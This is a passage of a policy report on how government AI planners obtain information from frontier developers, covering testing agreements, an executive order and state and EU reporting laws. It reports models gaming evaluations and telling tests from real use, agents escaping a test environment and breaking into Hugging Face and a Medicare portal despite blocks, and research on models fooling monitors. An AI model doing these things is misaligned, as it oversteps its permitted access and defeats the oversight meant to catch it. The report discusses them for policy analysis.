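# Formal links between government AI planners and frontier model developers

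## Government planners, model developers and the links between them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, in the United States chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Governments have to plan for the models' possible effects, and some have given that work to a planning body, an office or task force that assesses future AI risks and prepares the state's response. A planning body doesn't build models, so it must either learn about the next one from a company's development team, the people who train, test and run a frontier model before its public release, or wait for the release.

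A planning body may need to see models while a company is still developing them, not only at release. Much existing law tends to focus on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to product regulation, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that duties therefore begin with the sale. The paper points to two industries that the US government oversees earlier. Nuclear facilities have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must give the regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

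Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that waiting until release may be too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The finished model is also just a file, about a terabyte for the top openly available ones, and a government that deleted it could hardly prove to a rival government that no copy survived. The easiest time to prevent a dangerous model is therefore before or during training. The scope of this argument depends on which models count as dangerous, and Barnett's definition is broad. It includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify into a dangerous model. Planners worried about AI systems speeding up AI research cannot wait for release, because that work happens inside the company, whereas those worried about online fraud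 can accept most of the argument and still wait.

### What officials could learn at each stage

Development begins with pretraining. The team trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p, and the average over N tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

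L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave two tokens a probability of one half each would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the company's internal perplexity measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

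The figure roughly measures a model's general progress but does not show which abilities will appear. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki adds that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. The figure is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes several such problems, including that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capabilities without changing perplexity.

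That last gap is large. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, an official who watched only this measure would have seen very little change at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025. A simpler signal for planners is the start of a big pretraining run. Companies guard that news because competitors would learn of a new model well before its release.

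Reinforcement learning comes next. The team sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Most of the progress that thezvi finds missing from the perplexity graph came from this and other work after pretraining. Tests at this stage can reveal specific abilities, and outsiders can run them before training ends if the team shares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at one point in its training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes evaluations both during and after frontier training runs to find threats earlier. However, results from tests during training become outdated as training continues.

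Companies also make some of their most important safety decisions during training. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and it proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards suffice. It also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A government with formal links to each company could know this, whereas one that sees models only at release would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they had respected a threshold.

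Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often starts before release. Kwon and Casper describe how this use differs from a customer's. Employees may run versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, and the model may read the company's code, write new code and launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released product from user complaints, press reports and independent research, but they learn about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose.

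Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed when only the developer's own organisation can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition suits a planning body better, because the narrower one excludes a model once it goes on sale, although it may still be writing the code that trains its successor.

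Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a company could report how long its models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how much of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its monitors. This is close to the information a planner would want, because it bears on how fast AI research is being automated. Companies already disclose some of it piecemeal. Anthropic, for example, has said that Mythos Preview increased its staff's productivity by a factor of four on average, though this is a company's figure about its own product. The objections to reporting are commercial and strategic. Details of internal use could expose a company's methods, and news that a rival had shifted computing power to internal research could push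 others to hurry. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and reserving the detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

Evidence about a model becomes plentiful at release, when thousands of outsiders try it. Governments now get most of their access through pre-release testing, in which outsiders evaluate a nearly finished model, but this testing has become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Earlier access would not solve this by itself, because a checkpoint can also distinguish tests from real use. It would give testers more chances to catch the behaviour, and records of internal use would let them compare test results with how the model behaves in real work.

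The stages overlap in practice. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later part of its development, and Kwon and Casper note that a company can keep retraining an internal system with no version number to mark the change. It may therefore be unclear which model is covered by a rule that begins "before release".

### Testing, enforcing and planning

Public debate often conflates three government jobs that need different information. A testing body finds out what a particular model can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. An enforcement body decides whether a company has obeyed the law, and can compel or punish it if it hasn't. The European Commission's AI Office does this for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A planning body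 considers what the state should be ready for, including from models that nobody has trained yet. The American example is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Testers need the model itself and time to work on it, and enforcers need records that would stand up in a dispute. Planners need little of either, but they do need trends and early warning from several companies at once. A test report on one finished model is a poor substitute, because it may show that the model can help with a cyberattack without showing whether a much stronger model is six weeks or two years away.

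The confusion has practical consequences. CAISI can find a serious fault in a model, but its testing agreements are voluntary and a finding under them does not bar the release. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator either. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly has it examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches, which falls far short of imposing one. Reporting lines can blur the roles further. By November 2026 CAISI had been given a new name that included "Super Intelligence", and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This arrangement may bring test results to planners sooner, but it also makes it harder to say whom the testers work for.

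### Five properties of a formal link

A formal link, or standing channel, is a continuing, written arrangement by which information, access or instructions pass between a developer and a government body. Officials and companies often talk, but contact alone is not a formal link. Five properties describe a standing channel: what passes through it, at which stage of development, how often, with what legal force, and who must act on what arrives. The table applies these properties to an occasional briefing of officials by a chief executive, which is not a standing channel, and to the testing agreements that CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with earlier partners.

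| Property | Briefing by a chief executive | CAISI testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What passes | Whatever the executive chooses to say | Access to models, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed; shared information |
| Stage | Any, at the executive's choice | Before public release, with further assessment afterwards |
| How often | When the two sides happen to meet | Repeatedly (over 40 evaluations by May 2026), with no announced timetable |
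| Legal force | None | Written but voluntary |
| Who must act | Nobody | Nobody named; evaluators give feedback through an interagency task force, and companies may improve their products |

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* mentions the closest recent example of a briefing, a meeting between President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies in the week before he announced the force. Such meetings have one advantage for planners, which is that an executive can discuss a training run that has not begun, while a testing agreement covers only models that exist. But the officials cannot check what they hear, and the executive has no obligation to tell them if the plan changes.

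The agreement does far better on the first three properties, because it repeatedly gives government evaluators a model to examine. Its legal force is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major American laboratories now took part voluntarily and that CAISI itself still lacked permanent legal standing, so a laboratory could withdraw or CAISI could be dissolved. The agreement is hardly better than the briefing on the duty to act. Outsiders cannot score some arrangements at all. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

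### Four positions and where they part

Supporters of voluntary testing want to keep and extend agreements like CAISI's. They argue that companies hand over sensitive models more readily when the recipient cannot punish them, and that a voluntary scheme can change as fast as the technology does.

Others want laws that require developers to report to the government and give it the power to inspect them. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the law provides no independent way to verify these summaries, and supporters of inspection powers would add one.

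Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Their advocates doubt that written reports can keep up. They can cite an exercise described by Charnock and colleagues, in which a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

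Supporters of state direction, the most extensive kind of link, argue that if national security depends on frontier models, the government should steer their development through orders, funding or a project of its own. Its planners would then help set the aims of that work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the most extreme version as a US National Project racing for control of AI worldwide. They consider both this and leaving companies largely alone unacceptably dangerous.

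These camps disagree on three points. One is what military history shows. Armed forces have long had staffs that plan the use of weapons and bureaus that design, test or order them. The two have sometimes worked closely together and sometimes been largely separate. If the separated planners prepared for weapons that did not work as they expected, that supports giving government AI planners early and regular access to AI development. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a weapons bureau belongs to the same state as the planners, unlike OpenAI.

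Close ties may lead to capture, in which an overseer who depends on a company for access, information and perhaps a next job comes to serve the company's interests. Those most worried about capture prefer distance and legal powers, and are particularly concerned about embedded evaluators. Others reply that a distant overseer also depends on the company for all its information.

The last dispute is whether government can use what it learns. Charnock and colleagues think transparency about internal models is probably a precondition of effective policy. This is plausible, but transparency does not guarantee effective policy. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions what kinds of transparency governments should have into private AI development. The answer depends partly on who receives the information. A planning body gains little from seeing a checkpoint early if it has no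 technical staff to read a report on it and no authority to act on the findings.

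## The case for voluntary testing before release

A company can gain from letting government experts test an unreleased model. The testers may find a fault that its own staff missed, and some of them know classified information about weapons or foreign hackers that few AI company employees are allowed to see. The main reason to refuse is fear that officials will use what they learn to fine the company or stop the release. Supporters of voluntary testing would remove that fear by giving the testers no power to do either. They expect a developer to share more with such testers, and sooner, than with a regulator whose requests might lead to an enforcement case.

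Supporters can add that nobody yet knows how to write the rules. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), gives the example of an agent that books flights. Older tests looked only at the final booking, so they could miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in cases this simple. A law passed two years ago might have required the older kind of test. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says more generally that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

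The third argument is that voluntary testing avoids delays. Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it, so an understaffed authority holds up every model in its queue. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can release on its chosen date whether or not the testers have finished, and the government still gets practice in testing the best models. CAISI receives only $10 million a year, so a queue would be a real danger in the United States. One answer is to pay for more testers. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which also relies on developers' cooperation.

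### How the CAISI agreements work

The first agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced research and testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's own announcement of 5 May 2026, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the changes to directives from the secretary of commerce and to the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement also added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems.

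Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. But the voluntary testing arrangement began under President Biden, survived the move to an administration hostile to AI regulation, and then grew. A licensing law passed in 2024 would probably have had a harder time surviving that transition.

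Before an evaluation, developers frequently reduce or remove the model's safeguards. The ordinary version refuses many harmful requests, and companies often add separate filters that block dangerous answers, so a tester who asks it for help with a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. The version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use questions that a company's own staff could not write or mark because the answers are secret. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

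CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The evaluations of unreleased models are useful for planning because they gave officials evidence about abilities the public had not yet seen. The total is less informative because CAISI did not break it down by developer, say how long the evaluations lasted, or give an example of a product that a company had changed as a result.

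The best evidence for the argument from trust is that companies often hand over models without safeguards, which are more dangerous than the versions they will sell and which no law makes them provide. But this does not show that they would provide less if the law required testing. The drug companies that Kwon and Casper describe also give early results to a regulator, which can refuse to approve the drug. Supporters could answer that a drug regulator knows which documents it wants, whereas AI testers often work out what to ask for as they go, and a company that is merely complying has little reason to suggest a better question. That answer seems right for exploratory testing but is less convincing for simple facts that a planning body would want, such as whether a company has begun a large training run, because a developer could report those on a form.

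### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump created a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for access to models. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, and there is disagreement over whether CAISI or the NSA should lead.

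The testing process is a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can choose to withhold them.

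The departments had to design the framework with developers. It offers a company three steps, all of them optional:

1. The developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
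3. The developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This clause addressed a real worry, since some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs before sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The article adds that a draft from May had already ruled out such a requirement.

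The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than summaries of the order suggest, since they often describe the window as 30 days before release. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

The first step could be the most useful to a planning body because it lets a developer approach the government about a model still under development, whereas the CAISI announcement refers to models that are not yet publicly available. But the designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was very good at automating AI research but mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agreements more broadly cover capabilities and risks related to national security.

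The narrow focus makes more sense alongside section 2 of the order, which deals with defence. That section directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, again in voluntary collaboration with industry, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The 30 days can therefore be used to prepare defenders, which does not require a power to block the model. A developer has little reason to oppose this, because a wave of attacks using its new model would hurt it too. This is perhaps the clearest case in which cooperation could achieve most of what compulsion would.

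### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official also confirmed a meeting with industry for the next day, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the framework with officials (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

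The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that only participating companies would receive the details. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether any foreign government could. The order does not require publication, and on 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

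Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents.

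There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and so avoid the designation, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry the NSA. These reasons hardly apply to the rest of the framework. Rules on confidentiality, the length of access and the choice of trusted partners would be just as effective if they were public.

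Secrecy weakens the argument from trust, because outsiders can't judge the terms and small companies can't prepare for them. The Next Web argued that the classified benchmark, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day preview together create a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. "Gate" overstates the order, since a developer may decline, but the complaint about public challenge is fair, because a company that disagreed with its designation could not show the public why.

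Secrecy about the review framework hurts large companies least. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that have read the rules are the large ones, officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from left and right wants the document published. Open-source developers had some representation, because Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, sent staff to the August meetings. Their limited part in the preview still matters because early testing is most valuable for open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it after release if testers find a fault, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

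### Those who want less contact

Parts of the industry thought the government was asking for too much time. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, records that the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. The final figure of 30 days is much closer to what those officials wanted. They were probably worried about competition. A new model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, so a company that waited three months for the government while a competitor declined to take part would lose money. The order's opening section takes a similar view of regulation, crediting growth in AI to the removal of bureaucratic constraints.

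A different proposal is to leave most of the checking to private auditors. In September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, assign an internal team to check them, bring in an external auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord. The companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence, and the audits may find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed. The article also relays a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its promises, because they are public.

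That suggestion is also relevant to the testing framework. A voluntary public promise can acquire some legal force, but a promise a company makes under a secret framework is much harder to enforce that way because customers never heard it.

A planning body would learn very little from the accord by itself. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and National Law Review notes that no federal agency supervises compliance. Officials have already become more involved, however. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines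 are for setting up procedures and do not commit a company to tell the government what its models can do.

Another reason for wanting less contact is fear of how officials use informal influence. Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, with 50 organisations that used it to find and patch flaws in their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter item, reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to add another 70, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit distribution.

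The second reason for that objection is more worrying because it mixes safety with the government's interests as a customer. Informal pressure lacks the limits of a licensing law, under which officials would have to name the power they were using and a company could ask a court whether they had it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the June order as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutional machinery. Protect Democracy more bluntly accuses the administration of using regulatory power to set companies against each other and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The organisation recommends publication rather than keeping officials and developers apart, but its accusation also helps those who would keep officials away from unreleased models.

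The Cato article raises part of this concern too, although its politics are different. Its main criticism is that the accord does not specify when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. Opponents of licensing and supporters of legislation could therefore agree on written limits for officials, even if they disagree about whether companies should have legal duties set out in writing as well.

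### If a company declines, delays or ignores a finding

A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule or facing a penalty under the order. Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that a company that refused would not learn how its model performed on the classified benchmark, and would lose the government's help in choosing trusted partners and some goodwill in Washington. The Mythos episode suggests that the White House can pressure a company without a statute. The largest developers have cooperated, and five of them had agreements with CAISI by May 2026.

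This reply is strongest for a company that sells to banks, utilities or the government. It is weak for one that gives its model away or operates from abroad, although an American licensing law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. Participation was incomplete even among large American companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord but were not among the five developers in the May announcement. Reputation is also a poor incentive under a secret framework, because customers cannot object to a refusal they never hear about.

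A late delivery is harder to identify, because the order sets no minimum period. A developer that gave the government one day with a covered model would still be within "up to 30 days". Defenders can argue that this flexibility is useful, since a fixed wait would also delay a release that repaired a security flaw. They can add that companies and testers deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that always delivered models at the last minute would get hurried evaluations of little use to it. CAISI can also continue its work after release.

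That may be enough for the company's own products, but not for an openly released model, for the reason already given, or for a planning body, which needs the advance warning. Advocates of embedded evaluators argue that testing so close to release has serious limits even when the model arrives on time.

The last possibility is that testers report a serious fault and the company releases the model anyway. CAISI cannot prevent this, but defenders of voluntary testing have two good answers. First, the government can itself act on the finding, by warning hospitals and banks or by patching the software that the model can attack. This works well for cyberattacks but less well for other dangers, such as biological weapons, which no patch can stop. Second, the warning leaves a record. The Cato article argues that after an accident an audit would help the public and the courts distinguish recklessness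 or negligence from a true accident, and a government finding that the company had ignored could do the same.

Publishing test results would be a third answer. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The car regulator also sets binding standards, but publication alone gives buyers a reason to avoid an unsafe car and the manufacturer a reason to fix it. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, CAISI also shared information about AI models' capabilities with the public until the government directed it to stop, at a time of growing concern about the misuse of models such as Mythos.

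On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August members of Congress were asking why the publications had ended, and in November Associated Press reported that the publications had not resumed. By then CAISI had also lost staff and had no permanent director. One director had started and left within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. This weakens the claim that voluntary testing builds expertise in government, since the expertise is lost when people leave. Companies do not seem to have wanted the centre to weaken, as OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

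Even with the end of publication, CAISI can still share its findings with government planners through the TRAINS Taskforce. Customers, independent researchers and members of Congress lose more, and a voluntary scheme needs them to put pressure on companies that ignore what the testers found.

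## The case for reporting duties and inspection powers in law

A planning body that relies on voluntary disclosure may receive the least information when it needs it most. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its next model, or learns that its agents have broken into another organisation's network, risks lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed release if it tells the government. If it says nothing, officials cannot tell whether it is hiding a problem or has none to report. Developers could still conceal problems under a legal duty to report, but they would be breaking the law, and employees who would keep quiet about an embarrassment may be less willing to keep quiet about a violation.

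Companies' voluntary commitments vary considerably. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of such commitments, credits OpenAI with formal incident response plans but found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. A company that volunteers information also decides how much to share. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local (2026), the company limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

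The other main argument is fairness between companies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A competitor that had kept a similar incident quiet would have faced neither. If every developer must report, an honest report no longer singles out the company that makes it.

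One developer's disclosure can prompt another's without a law, however. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This supports voluntary disclosure, but Anthropic began its review only after a competitor's incident had become news.

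A reporting law need not replace voluntary testing, and developers could go on working informally with CAISI's testers alongside it.

### What the existing laws require

The European Union has the widest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached, so the notice can arrive while training is still under way. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code.

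A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a model report before they put a model on the European market. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure that requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They object that the Code does not specify what information developers should give about internal deployment. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, which range from 2 days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, through 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

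California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

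- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
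- The developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The part of SB 53 most relevant to planners concerns internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The word "any" is a weakness, because a company that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. The law does require each large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, but the developer writes the framework. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment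 triggers a duty, but the assessment has no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less.

The internal-use summaries may also never reach a federal planner. SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries, and another restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

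SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a model. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks if they take serious concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. Whistleblowers could partly make up for the lack of inspectors. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

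New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. Arnold and Llerena report that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The table compares the European, Californian and New York rules.

| | European Union | California | New York |
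|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; large ones also report on internal use | Large frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| At which stage | On reaching the computing threshold; before release; after incidents | At release (to the public); every three months on internal use; after incidents | At release (to the public); periodically on internal use; after incidents |
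| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. It might reasonably treat the Californian penalty as a minor business cost, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

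### The federal rule of 2023 and the dispute over state laws

The United States once had a federal reporting duty that suited planners better than the state laws do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests if they were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover activities planned for the following six months.

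Under the department's proposal, officials would have learned of a large training run before it began, which the CAISI agreements do not offer. But the department never finalised the proposal, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do so without Congress because the duty rested on a previous president's order. The voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute survived the same change of government, which is awkward for supporters of compulsion but also gives them a good reason to want an act of Congress.

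The Trump administration has also opposed many state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding SB 53 would take a court ruling or a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. In September 2026 Mission Local noted that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

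### Two incidents as tests

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's researchers had assigned an internal model to research public spending on medicine, and that the agent got around repeated blocks. OpenAI said the material the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

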